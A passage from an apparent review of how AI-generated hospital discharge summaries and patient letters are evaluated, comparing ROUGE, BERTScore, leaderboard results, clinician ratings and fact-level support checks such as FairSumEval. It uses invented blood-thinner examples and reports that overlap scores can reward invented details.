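| B: patient takes both drugs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C: patient takes neither drug | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| D: correct, reworded | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
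| E: drug names swapped | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Every dangerous version scores higher than the safe one. E, which would keep the patient on the old drug at a new dose and stop them taking the new one, gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it contains exactly the same words as A. ROUGE-L takes word order into account and so gives E a lower score, but that score is still five times as high as D's.

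The example also makes ROUGE look more sensitive to errors than it would be with a real letter. B's error changes one word in 19 and lowers the score by 0.05. In a 400-word letter, the same error would lower the score by 0.0025, far less than if a model wrote "phone" for "call" a few times.

### BERTScore and similar words

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduces a metric meant to give credit for paraphrase. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". Counting shared words gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same thing as the reference.

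1. The software splits both texts into tokens. A common word is one token, while an unusual one, such as a drug name, may become several fragments.
2. A language model assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The original choice was BERT, a Google model from 2018, and for English Zhang and colleagues recommend a larger relative called RoBERTa. The vectors are contextual, meaning that they depend on the surrounding words, so "discharge" gets one vector in "discharge from hospital" and another in "discharge from the wound".
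3. The software computes the cosine similarity between every token in one text and every token in the other. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.
4. For each token in the reference, the software keeps only the highest similarity to any token in the generated text. The average of these best matches is the recall. The same procedure in the other direction, starting from each token in the generated text, gives the precision.
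5. F1 combines precision and recall by the same formula as in ROUGE.

Suppose, with invented similarities and each word treated as one token, that "keep" in version B matches "stop" in version A at 0.85 and that the other 18 words match perfectly. Recall and precision are then both (18 + 0.85) ÷ 19, and B scores 0.99. The similarity between "keep" and "stop" hardly affects the result, since B would score 0.95 even if it were 0. In a real calculation, the similarities for neighbouring words would also change slightly, because their vectors depend on context.

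BERTScore can be more lenient than ROUGE about an omission, as version C shows. All 12 of C's words match perfectly, so precision is 1. The seven words of the missing apixaban sentence have no counterpart in C, but step 4 still pairs each with the most similar word there, which adds to recall. If those matches average 0.7, recall is (12 + 4.9) ÷ 19, or 0.89, and F1 is 0.94, compared with only 0.77 for ROUGE-1.

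D gains most from the change. If its best matches average 0.85 in both directions, its score rises from 0.34 to 0.85. That is much fairer to a correct paraphrase, but D still scores below the two versions that could hurt the patient.

#### Weighting, rescaling and length

BERTScore has an optional weighting, called inverse document frequency, that gives rare words more influence. A token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it. If 5 of 100 discharge letters mention apixaban, its weight is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If 90 contain the word "not", its weight is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. Weighting would therefore help by increasing the penalty for losing "apixaban" in version C. But a lost "not" would count for only about a thirtieth as much as a lost drug name, though either loss can reverse what the patient does. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting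 helped on image captions and made little consistent difference in translation, and they left it out of most of their experiments.

Raw BERTScores also tend to crowd into the upper part of the scale, because even unrelated texts get fairly high similarities. Zhang and colleagues estimated a baseline *b*, the average score of a million pairs of random sentences, and rescaled:

Rescaled score = (score − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

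With an invented baseline of 0.8, the invented scores for B, C and D become 0.96, 0.71 and 0.25. Rescaling widens the gaps between the scores but cannot change their order.

Length causes a more practical problem because BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, and the standard BERTScore software cuts off any text beyond that. This limit is roughly 400 words of plain English, or fewer if the text contains many drug names, which split into several tokens. The 866-word letters that GPT-4o wrote in the German cardiology study would lose about half their content. If the medicines came near the end, an error in them could not affect the score.

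### Paraphrases and reversals

BERT is trained largely to predict hidden words, and words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors. In "___ taking warfarin", for example, "stop", "keep", "start" and "avoid" all fit. This lets BERTScore treat "phone" and "call" as near equivalents, but it also means the score may barely distinguish "stop" from "keep", "left" from "right", or "5 mg" from "50 mg". The model's use of context helps somewhat, but BERTScore averages over every token, so one sharp disagreement barely lowers the score when most other tokens match well.

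Zhang and colleagues tested their measure on pairs of questions that shared most of their words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A good measure should score paraphrases above pairs like this, in which swapped words change the meaning. They reported the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase outscores a randomly chosen non-paraphrase, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

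| Measure | Ordinary question pairs | Pairs with swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |

ROUGE-L performed close to chance on the swapped pairs. BERTScore did better, which supports its designers' claim that it is more robust, but it still ranked a non-paraphrase above a true paraphrase nearly a third of the time. A BERT model trained on examples of such swaps reached 0.831, so a model can learn to tell many of these pairs apart.

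In *APPLS* (2023), Guo and colleagues built a testbed for measures of plain-language summaries from two collections of summaries of scientific papers. They wanted a measure to be sensitive to four qualities: informativeness, simplification, coherence and faithfulness. They altered the texts in controlled ways, each meant to change one quality without affecting the others. To test faithfulness, for example, they changed facts by swapping numbers or negating sentences. A measure sensitive to faithfulness should change more as more facts are altered. None of the more than a dozen measures they tried captured all four qualities. Language models from 2023 and 2024, prompted to grade the texts, were not very sensitive to altered facts either.

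In their 2026 primer, McKinney and colleagues warn that BERTScore and similar measures can be insensitive to negations, numbers and named entities such as drugs. They add that word-overlap measures may penalize a correct answer worded differently from the reference, and that both types were designed for shorter texts than language models now write.

Clinicians' ratings suggest how much this matters for medical summaries. Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025), in *Afrispeech-Dialog*, had nine language models summarize simulated consultations between doctors and patients who spoke African-accented English. The summaries resembled clinical notes and were not written for patients. Clinicians rated them on six criteria, including whether the treatment plan was accurate and whether any information was invented. Llama3-Med42-8B, a medical model, had the second-highest BERTScore, 90.6 out of 100,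 but the clinicians gave it only 51.1%. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of the same size, had a BERTScore of 86.4 and a clinicians' rating of 65.9%. Across the eight models with both figures, the correlation between them is about −0.3. Eight models are too few to show that higher BERTScores go with lower ratings, but BERTScore clearly did not predict which summaries the clinicians preferred.

In the same experiment, the researchers also had the models summarize automatic transcripts instead of human ones. The automatic transcripts had about 24 word errors per 100 words in the medical conversations, yet the average BERTScore rose slightly, from 88.5 to 89.0. OpenAI's o1 model, acting as a judge that checked for key details from the human transcripts, lowered its average slightly, from 67.4% to 65.3%, as it should with faulty input. Its ratings also correlated at 0.82 with the clinicians'.

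### "Discharge Me!" and its clinicians

The leaderboard of the 2024 competition "Discharge Me!" had eight measures. Five count matching words or word sequences: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 (which counts pairs of adjacent words), ROUGE-L, BLEU-4 and METEOR (which also accepts synonyms and shared word stems). The other three were BERTScore, MEDCON (which compares the medical concepts in two texts) and AlignScore (a trained model's estimate of factual consistency).

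Xu and colleagues scored each system on 250 hidden cases. They averaged the results over the two sections and weighted the eight measures equally, so word matching made up five-eighths of the final score. A system that wrote fluent, correct instructions in its own words would have been at a disadvantage against one that had learned the phrasing of Beth Israel Deaconess doctors.

The winner, WisPerMed, scored 0.332 overall, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.45 and a BERTScore of 0.44. Its ROUGE-1 is slightly above that of the reworded version D and far below that of version B. Its BERTScore, equivalent to 44 out of 100, is far below the 85 to 91 in the study of consultations, but differences in settings, such as the choice of model or rescaling, probably explain much of that gap. Scores from separate papers are comparable only if the settings match. Studies use different versions of BERTScore, so Xu and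 colleagues scored every team in a companion competition on radiology reports with the same script.

Competing on such a score can encourage teams to choose summaries by length, as WisPerMed did. The team ran several fine-tuned language models and, for each patient, took the text from the best-ranked model whose output was 100 to 180 words long. This rule did best on the dataset, partly because longer outputs tended to contain invented details or repetition. But a patient with ten medicines and three follow-up appointments may need more than 180 words.

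After the competition, six clinicians reviewed texts from the six leading teams. Three of them rated each team's work from 1 to 5 on completeness, correctness (including how likely an error was to affect later care) and how it compared overall with the doctor's original. The table shows the automatic score and the clinicians' average ratings for each section, with ranks in brackets.

| Team | Automatic score | Clinicians: patient instructions | Clinicians: hospital course |
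|---|---|---|---|
| WisPerMed | 0.332 (1) | 3.49 (3) | 3.29 (1) |
| HarmonAI Lab at Yale | 0.300 (2) | 3.52 (2) | 2.44 (4) |
| aehrc | 0.297 (3) | 3.69 (1) | 2.10 (6) |
| EPFL-MAKE | 0.289 (4) | 2.91 (4) | 2.58 (2) |
| UF-HOBI | 0.286 (5) | 2.70 (5) | 2.49 (3) |
| de ehren | 0.284 (6) | 2.43 (6) | 2.27 (5) |

When Xu and colleagues combined the two sections, the clinicians ranked the six teams in the same order as the automatic score did. The chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 720, so the automatic score reflected something clinicians value.

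On the patient instructions alone, the top three came out in reverse order. The clinicians preferred aehrc, whose system used PRIMERA, a model for long documents, and had the best correctness rating, 4.55 against 4.00 for WisPerMed. But aehrc came last of the six on the hospital course, so its third place on the leaderboard was an average of a very good result and a poor one. A hospital choosing a system for patient letters by the combined score would have picked WisPerMed, whose instructions the clinicians rated less correct.

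This is only modest evidence against overlap scores themselves. The leaderboard did not give separate automatic scores for each section, so the problem may lie in the averaging rather than the measures. The top three were within 0.2 points of one another on the instructions, and pairs of clinicians often disagreed. The clinicians judged completeness by whether a text captured the important information in the doctor's version, so their ratings also depend partly on the reference, including any faults in it.

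### Physicians' preferences in 2023

Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, measured how well overlap scores match physicians' preferences. The models are now old (the best was GPT-4), and the texts were not for patients to take home. Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries with those of medical experts, without knowing which was which, and judged which was more complete, more correct and more concise. The summaries were conclusions of radiology reports, lists of a hospital patient's problems, and short versions of questions that patients had sent to a medical library.

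The correlations between the automatic scores and the physicians' ratings were about 0.2, so even the better measures explain only about 4% of the variation. BERTScore and MEDCON correlated most strongly with preferences about correctness, and BLEU and ROUGE-L with preferences about completeness. The link between word overlap and completeness makes sense because a longer text has more chances to share words with the reference.

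Overlap scores measured how closely GPT-4's summary resembled the expert's, while physicians rated which of the two was better. To correlate them, Van Veen and colleagues used only the strength of the physician's preference and ignored its direction, reasoning that if two summaries were identical, they would overlap perfectly and physicians would have no preference. The correlation of 0.2 therefore shows that less overlap went with somewhat stronger preferences, but not whether physicians preferred the model's summary or the expert's.

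Across the three qualities combined, physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of comparisons, the expert's in 19%, and neither in 45%. An overlap score penalizes differences from the expert's summary whether they make the text better or worse.

Results in the same paper show how little BERTScore can change. The team gave GPT-3.5 different roles before it summarized chest X-ray reports. As "an expert medical professional", it scored 35.5 on ROUGE-L and 90.5 on BERTScore. As a "mystical wizard in Middle Earth", it scored 27.8 and 89.7.

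### Overlap and a simulated patient's exam

*DischargeSim*, the 2025 benchmark with a simulated patient, lets readers compare overlap scores with a measure closer to the purpose of a discharge text. GPT-4o-mini played the patient and used each model's summary to answer multiple-choice questions checked by medical experts, so the exam mainly tests whether the summary contained the information.

GPT-5-mini's summaries gave the best exam result, but the model ranked sixth of 18 on ROUGE-L. LLaMA3.1-70B, which ranked first on ROUGE-L, was less than one percentage point behind it on the exam, a difference too small to mean much. The comparison with Qwen2.5-72B is more informative. GPT-5-mini and Qwen had almost the same ROUGE-L scores (0.245 and 0.255), but the patient who read Qwen's summaries answered 73.4% of the questions correctly, ten percentage points lower than with GPT-5-mini's.

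Across all 18 models, however, ROUGE-L and the exam result rise together, with a Pearson correlation of about 0.9. The models range from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which got barely half the questions right, to systems at least a hundred times its size. ROUGE-L easily separates these extremes but is much less useful for a hospital choosing among several good models.

Machine translation has the same pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on German-to-English translation, BERTScore's averages for 16 translation systems had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with human judgements. Agreement on individual sentences was much weaker, with a Kendall correlation of 0.55 for BERTScore and 0.42 for BLEU. The two kinds of correlation are on different scales, but the drop is far too large for that to explain. Averaging over thousands of sentences cancels out the errors on each one. But a patient receives one letter,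 and a system's high average is no evidence that this letter names the right drug.

### Where overlap scores earn their place

Overlap scores are attractive mainly because they take little time and computing power. Zhang and colleagues' software scored 192.5 sentence pairs a second on a gaming graphics card, and plain ROUGE needs no graphics card. Discharge letters take longer to score than single sentences, but a hospital could still score thousands in an afternoon, whereas a clinician needs several minutes for each.

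This makes overlap scores suitable for comparing versions of one system. Suppose a hospital has scored letters for 500 patients, and then changes its prompt or receives a model update from its supplier. It can generate the letters again and score them against the same references with the same settings. If average ROUGE-1 recall drops from 0.50 to 0.35, somebody should read a sample of the new letters before any go to patients. The cause may be harmless, such as plainer wording, or the model may have started leaving out follow-up appointments.

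For this purpose, precision and recall are more useful separately than combined in F1, which hides the difference between lost content and paraphrasing. Version C has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.63, so everything in it matches the reference, but it covers only part of the reference and has probably lost content. Version D has low values for both, as a paraphrase would.

ROUGE-1 recall detects large omissions well. If a model drops the whole medication section, a quarter of the reference may be lost, and recall falls accordingly. Dropping the only sentence about apixaban from a 400-word letter removes just seven words and lowers recall by less than two percentage points. A change of that size could as easily come from the model writing "doctor" where the reference has "physician".

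## The physician's summary as the standard of comparison

Even a better metric than ROUGE or BERTScore, one that recognised every paraphrase and caught every changed dose, would only measure how far a generated text departs from what a doctor wrote. That measurement is useful only if the model could, and should, have produced the doctor's text.

A physician's discharge summary can contain information that is missing from the earlier notes. Doctors use it to hand over care as well as to summarize the stay, and they add decisions from the last morning, things the patient told them at the bedside and their own reasoning. Researchers often assume that it only summarizes the notes. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (Shing, Shivade and colleagues, 2021) calls it "a natural target for summarization", since it is meant to summarize the stay.

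### Sorting facts with FairSumEval

In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a physician's summary a model could have written from the notes. They used 200 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, with data from the same Boston hospital. Two open 70-billion-parameter models from 2024, the general Llama-3.3-70B and the medical Med42-v2-70B, wrote a full discharge summary for clinicians from each patient's notes.

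The team's method, FairSumEval, has four steps:

1. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, splits the physician's summary and the generated one into single facts, such as one diagnosis or one dose.
2. It checks whether the notes support each fact in every detail. A fact that is merely plausible does not count as supported.
3. It checks whether the other summary contains the fact.
4. The software sorts the facts into matches (in both summaries), omissions (only in the physician's) and additions (only in the model's), and divides each group by whether the notes support the fact.

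"Omission" is a broad term here. It includes facts that the notes never contained, so the model had no chance to include them.

The team then calculates two overlap figures, one for supported facts and one for unsupported facts:

Overlap = *M* ÷ (*R* + *G* − *M*)

*R* is the number of such facts in the physician's summary, and *G* is the number in the generated summary. *M* is the average of the number of physician's facts that the generated summary contains and the number of generated facts that the physician's summary contains. The two counts differ because GPT-OSS splits each text into facts separately. An overlap of 1 means the two summaries have the same content.

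| Totals for 200 admissions | Physicians | Llama-3.3-70B | Med42-v2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 33,522 | 10,417 | 11,900 |
| Facts the notes support | 6,301 (18.8%) | 6,814 (65.4%) | 7,560 (63.5%) |
| Physicians' supported facts that the model included | | 2,091 (33%) | 2,700 (43%) |
| Physicians' unsupported facts that the model included | | 516 (1.9%) | 650 (2.4%) |
| Supported facts that only the model included | | 3,574 | 4,829 |

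The average overlap on supported facts was 0.255 for Llama and 0.236 for Med42. On unsupported facts it was 0.030 and 0.026.

These figures limit how well any summary of the notes can score against the physician's. A summary that included every supported fact from the physician's text and nothing else, scored by a measure that recognised every match, would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.188 and an F1 of only 0.32, the highest possible for those notes.

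The physician's summary still helps show which facts matter. Both models left out more than half of the facts that the physician included and the notes supported, and a reviewer would want to know why. But the physician's selection is not always better. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), a study of simulated primary care records, raters scored the AI's summary higher than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases. Some of the supported facts that only the models included may also have belonged in the physician's summary.

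### How firm is the 18.8%?

The exact figure depends on the data and the judge. MIMIC-III has notes from intensive care but not from other wards or outpatient clinics. Dua and colleagues also gave the models no laboratory tables or medication orders, so a potassium level that a doctor copied from the results screen could count as unsupported. The models could take in only about 5,650 tokens of notes, so the team had to cut the later notes for 86 of the 200 patients. This cut does not explain the low figure, because support was even lower, at 14.3%, among the 114 patients whose notes fitted in full.

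Five clinicians checked 20 of GPT-OSS's judgements about support and agreed with 19. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checked about 800 and agreed with 90% of the "supported" labels and 86% of the "unsupported" ones. If Claude was right every time it disagreed with GPT-OSS, and GPT-OSS's error rates were the same for facts in the physicians' summaries as in the models', the notes would support roughly 28% of the physicians' facts, so most would still be unsupported.

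An earlier study, *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* (Ando, Okumura and colleagues, 2022), used a more generous standard and found much more support. Medical professionals compared 24 summaries from five Japanese hospitals with the inpatient records, and also accepted information that a professional could easily infer. They found a source for 61% of the content, which would limit even an ideal model to an F1 of 0.76. The share without a source ranged from 23% at one hospital to 60% at another, so the same model could score very differently at two hospitals because they keep records differently.

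### Why an unsupported fact can be true

Ando and colleagues also traced the sources of the missing 39%. About 43% of it came from the patient's past clinical records and 18% from referral letters. Another 11%, including the patient's state at discharge, plans for afterwards and the doctor's reasoning, came from no document. This undocumented material made up 30% of the missing content in the part of the summary about the hospital stay.

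*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), by Adams, Shing and colleagues, compared the Brief Hospital Course in MIMIC-III discharge summaries with the earlier notes and classed 59% of its sentences as unsupported. The unsupported facts in its examples are ordinary. One doctor wrote that a chest tube came out "without complications", while the matching note recorded only its removal. Another wrote that a woman with a frequent cough had received two cough medicines, but the matching notes mentioned the cough and neither medicine. Both statements are probably true, because the doctors were there. The team trained a model to rewrite such sentences until the notes supported them. Models that learned from the rewritten references were more faithful to their sources, but the rewriting also removed true information about patients.

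People find it harder to judge whether a patient's record supports a doctor's summary than an AI-written one. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan et al., 2025), three clinicians checked each statement in hospital-course summaries for 100 MIMIC-III patients. They agreed on 88.5% of the statements from summaries by Llama 3.1 70B, but on only 73.3% of those from doctors' summaries. Chung and colleagues point out that the doctors could draw on other units' notes and conversations with the patient, whereas the model had only the notes in the database.

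An unsupported fact in a doctor's summary may come from the bedside. A model has no such source, so its unsupported facts are inferences, distortions or inventions. About a third of the facts in the two models' summaries were unsupported.

### Losing points for not inventing an appointment

Suppose a doctor writes, "Stop taking warfarin. Take one apixaban tablet twice a day. See the heart clinic in two weeks." The notes record the change of drug but not the clinic visit, which the doctor arranged after writing the last note. Three drafts copy the two sentences about medicines exactly and differ only in how they end.

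| How the draft ends | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|
| With the medicines, and nothing about follow-up | 0.74 |
| "See the heart clinic in six weeks." (invented) | 0.94 |
| "Ask the ward when your next appointment is." | 0.63 |

The draft with the invented date scores highest, though it would send the patient to the clinic four weeks late. The lowest score goes to the draft that tells the patient to ask. A perfect measure of similarity would penalize the wrong date, but it would still give 1.00 to a draft that correctly guessed "two weeks" with nothing in the model's input to support the date. Tuning a system on such scores would encourage guessing.

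FairSumEval avoids this by scoring the medicines and the appointment separately. All three drafts match the doctor's text on everything the notes support, and the appointment affects only the other score.

ROUGE and BLEU scores mix the two. Dua and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each measure and each of the two overlap figures across the 200 admissions.

| Measure and model | Correlation with overlap on supported facts | Correlation with overlap on unsupported facts |
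|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, Llama | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L, Med42 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| BLEU-4, Llama | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| BLEU-4, Med42 | −0.06 | 0.36 |

A high ROUGE-L or BLEU score therefore reflected agreement on unsupported facts, which the model could not have found in its input, more than good use of the notes. One likely reason is that unsupported facts make up four-fifths of the physician's text and so supply most of the words to match. Some of the agreement may also come from stock phrasing rather than lucky guesses. BERTScore showed the same pattern for Llama but did not clearly follow either supported or unsupported facts for Med42, so it is not a reliable substitute. When the team repeated the analysis with two Google models from 2025, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, ROUGE-L and BLEU again followed the unsupported facts more closely.

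The missing content still matters to the reader. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026) describes a rehabilitation clinician's complaint about an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the medicines, but did not explain why the patient was on an unusual combination of painkillers or whether anyone planned to reduce a dose. A low score against a physician's summary might reflect that kind of gap, which a clinician can fill, or might equally reflect careless use of the notes. The score alone cannot distinguish the two.

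### Two comparisons on MIMIC-III

Clinical notes overlap only partly with the physician's summary, even before a model rewrites them. Landes, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization*, joined each patient's MIMIC-III notes into one text and scored it against the physician's summary. ROUGE-1 was 28.0%, ROUGE-2 9.7%, ROUGE-L 12.4% and BLEU 6.4%. Length probably accounts for part of the gap, since notes can be many times as long as a summary. In the 2026 version, *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation*, the team treats ROUGE and BLEU only as "a coarse reference".

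Landes and colleagues also built a system that only copies sentences from the notes. A clinical informatics fellow and a medical student rated 133 of its summaries, giving them an average of 5 out of 5 for correctness and 1, the lowest possible score, for completeness. Much of the low completeness score is because the system discarded most sentences, but the team also suggests that doctors had written their summaries from their own experience of the patient.

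These results cast doubt on studies that rank models by similarity to the original summary. In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), Tiago Rodrigues and Carla Teixeira Lopes had five models write summaries for clinicians from the notes of 982 MIMIC-III admissions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came first, with a ROUGE-1 of 30.9% when its prompt included one example summary, while GPT-4 reached 22.3% with the same kind of prompt. The unsummarized notes in the study by Landes and colleagues scored 28.0%, higher than every system here except the top one. The two teams used different patients and perhaps different settings, so this is only a rough comparison, but it does not suggest that a few points of ROUGE measure skill at summarizing.

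The sections a patient depends on most had some of the lowest scores. Gemini's ROUGE-1 was 43% for the name of the hospital service but about 4% for both discharge medicines and follow-up instructions. Rodrigues and Lopes conclude that doctors decide on medicines and follow-up only when they write the summary. In their test set, the doctors' summaries were about as long as the notes, at roughly 2,080 words each, which is odd unless much of the summaries' content comes from elsewhere.

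Adding the example to Gemini's prompt raised ROUGE-1 from 23.3% to 30.9%, while SummaC, an automatic measure of consistency with the notes, fell from 64.9% to 57.1%. The example probably taught the model the hospital's style, but details from it may also have ended up in the summaries. The proprietary models sometimes invented details, such as advice to follow a "low-residue diet", and Gemini was more prone to this.

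A clinician who reviewed three admissions preferred GPT-4, which scored 3 out of 5 for correctness each time, while Gemini scored 2. One reviewer and three patients are too few to establish which model is better, but the reversal shows that the model closest to the doctors' text may not be the one a clinician prefers.

### When the source record is the finished summary

Many patient-facing systems start from a finished discharge summary instead of raw notes, as in the NYU and German cardiology studies. This removes most of the information gap between the doctor and the model. The doctor has already written down the new medicines and the clinic visit, so a model that leaves out the appointment has omitted something in its input, and one that gives a different date has contradicted that input.

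When the physician's summary is the reference for an overlap score, a patient version that copies it word for word gets a perfect score, even though it is no easier for the patient to understand.

The physician's summary may itself be wrong. In *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* (2012), about one in three summaries had inaccurate medication details when compared with the chart. A model that faithfully simplifies such a summary will repeat the mistake, and a reviewer needs to check the chart to find it.

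### When the reference is for clinicians and the output is for patients

A summary written for clinicians can be a misleading reference for patient-facing text, even if the model had all the information the physician had. Doctors include examination findings and laboratory values because the next doctor needs them. Patients usually do not need them, so a good patient-facing text leaves many of them out, and each one counts as an omission when the text is compared with the reference. *What's in a Summary?* (2021), by Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues, calls the Brief Hospital Course a "proxy reference" for a summary of the stay, and that section is an even more distant proxy for a letter to the patient.

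Useful additions can also be counted as errors. "Apixaban is a blood thinner" is true and helps the patient, but the doctor had no reason to tell a colleague, and the notes may never say it. FairSumEval's rules would class it as an unsupported addition, along with an invented diagnosis. Dua and colleagues tested only summaries for clinicians, so applying the method to patient-facing texts would require a separate category for explanations.

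The hospitals in the study by Rust and colleagues each had their own template, and the doctors' summaries varied considerably in style, content and length. The same AI-written summary could therefore score differently depending on which doctor's summary of the stay it was compared with.

A fairer reference would be a text a clinician wrote for the patient from the same record the model received. Such texts are scarce. Rodrigues and Lopes describe a 2024 study in which Goswami and colleagues used Llama 2 to condense 700 finished discharge reports for patients. The researchers had no references to train the model on, so they generated them first.

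## Statements the medical record does not support

Reference summaries written by people for patients are scarce, but the source record is always available. Checking each statement in a summary against the record would catch the error in version B of the blood-thinner instruction. The result depends on what counts as support, though, and that is harder to define for plain-language texts.

### Four kinds of unsupported statement

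An unsupported statement is one that the source record does not back up. In *AgenticSum*, Piya and Beheshti (2026) define hallucination in clinical summaries similarly, and give inferred diagnoses and treatments as typical examples. The definition covers four situations, shown here with invented examples.

| Case | Source record | Patient's text | Does the record bear it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | No mention of allergies | "You are allergic to penicillin." | No, it has nothing on the subject |
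| Changed fact | "Warfarin stopped" | "Keep taking warfarin." | No, it contradicts the text |
| Misleading simplification | "6 mm lung nodule, probably benign, repeat CT in 12 months" | "The spot on your lung is harmless." | Only in part |
| True explanation | "Started apixaban" | "Apixaban is a blood thinner." | Not in so many words, but it is true of the drug |

The medical record clearly does not support invented or changed facts, even if an invented fact happens to be true. Dropping a single character can change a fact, as when 2.5 mg becomes 25 mg, and so can dropping the word "not" or expanding an abbreviation wrongly.

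The misleading simplification is harder to classify. A lenient checker would pass it because "harmless" is a fair everyday word for "benign". But the sentence leaves out the doctor's "probably", and a patient who reads that the spot is harmless may miss the follow-up scan the doctor ordered. The definition works here only if the checker applies it to what a patient would take the sentence to mean, and careful checkers can disagree about that.

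The true explanation fails if the checker applies the definition literally, as FairSumEval's rules would require. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) counts such additions as inconsistent with the source even when they are accurate. That was reasonable for the news summarizers of the time, because earlier research had found that most of what they added was false, but it makes less sense for a patient's letter.

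A better rule is to require support in the record for statements about this patient and medical accuracy for statements about medicine in general. Some sentences must meet both requirements. "Apixaban is a blood thinner for your irregular heartbeat" explains the drug and also states why this patient takes it. If the record doesn't give the reason, the model has made up a common one, and the patient may be taking the drug for a clot in the leg instead.

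### Marking up 200 patient summaries

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used a similar rule. Two sixth-year German medical students who already worked in hospital marked the unsupported words in 100 doctor-written patient summaries from MIMIC-IV and 100 model-written ones. The protocol allowed facts from the Brief Hospital Course, as well as general medical knowledge and advice such as "Please take your medications as prescribed".

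The protocol had eleven labels. Nine were for kinds of unsupported fact, such as a condition, a time or a single word, and the other two were for contradicted and incorrect facts. The students labelled each text separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

The students marked 286 passages in the doctors' summaries and 114 in the models'. Because the doctors could draw on more than the Brief Hospital Course, the team says the passages marked in their summaries should not usually be regarded as errors. The most common label for both groups was the unsupported word, such as "mild" before "pneumonia" when the record gave no severity. Only 15 of the doctors' passages and 7 of the models' contradicted the record, so a checker that looked only for contradictions would have missed about 95% of what the students marked.

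Each student took 12 to 18 minutes to label a summary, even though the team had chosen cases with short records. The labels were also partly subjective. In the model-written summaries, both students had independently marked only 59% of the passages on the final list. The results of testing an automatic checker against such labels are therefore uncertain too.

### What cleaner examples changed

Doctors' summaries contain many details that are missing from the model's input, so a model trained on them may learn to add unsupported details. To test this, Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the unsupported passages in the 100 doctor-written summaries by hand. They then trained one copy of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. They also tested GPT-4 with five original examples in its prompt, with five cleaned ones, and with none. Each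 version wrote summaries for the same 20 patients.

| Model and examples | Unsupported passages per summary | Missing key facts per summary | Medical jargon terms per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

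Cleaning the examples cut Llama's unsupported passages by 40% without losing key facts, though its summaries contained somewhat more jargon. GPT-4's unsupported passages fell from 14 to 8 in total, a change the team calls marginal. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 20 patients and the summaries differed widely. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones, so a hospital that puts sample letters in its prompt should first check them against the notes.

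In a constructed example, the record mentioned that a woman with pneumonia took metformin, a diabetes drug. Llama trained on the original summaries told her to increase it to 1000 mg twice a day, which the record did not support. Llama trained on the cleaned summaries gave no dose, but both versions told her to continue antibiotics at home, which was also unsupported. Hegselmann and colleagues describe nearly all of these additions as reasonable advice of the kind doctors often give. That seems too generous for the metformin dose, because changing a dose is a decision about a specific patient rather than general advice.

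The usual automatic metrics did not track faithfulness. LED, an older and smaller model that the team had trained on about 80,000 doctor-written summaries, had the highest ROUGE-1 and BERTScore. Its ROUGE-1 was 43.8, compared with 40.6 for Llama 2 70B and 38.3 for GPT-4 without examples. But when the two students rated the summaries' consistency with the record from 1 to 5, LED's median was 3 and Llama 2's was 4, and GPT-4 did significantly better than both. LED had learned to reproduce the doctors' texts most closely, including their unsupported details. The change in ranking involves only a handful of models, and the team trained some of them on different examples for the two comparisons, but it is direct evidence from texts meant for patients.

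### Human lay summaries with more unsupported content

Counting every addition as an error can make human writing look unreliable. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reported unsupported content in 40.6% of the facts in human-written lay summaries of research papers, compared with 9.6% in scientific summaries by language models.

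Ten models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the scientific summaries from the titles and abstracts of papers on prostate cancer. A panel of five models split the summaries into claims and voted on whether the title and abstract supported each one. A claim counted as a hallucination if at least three of the five rejected it.

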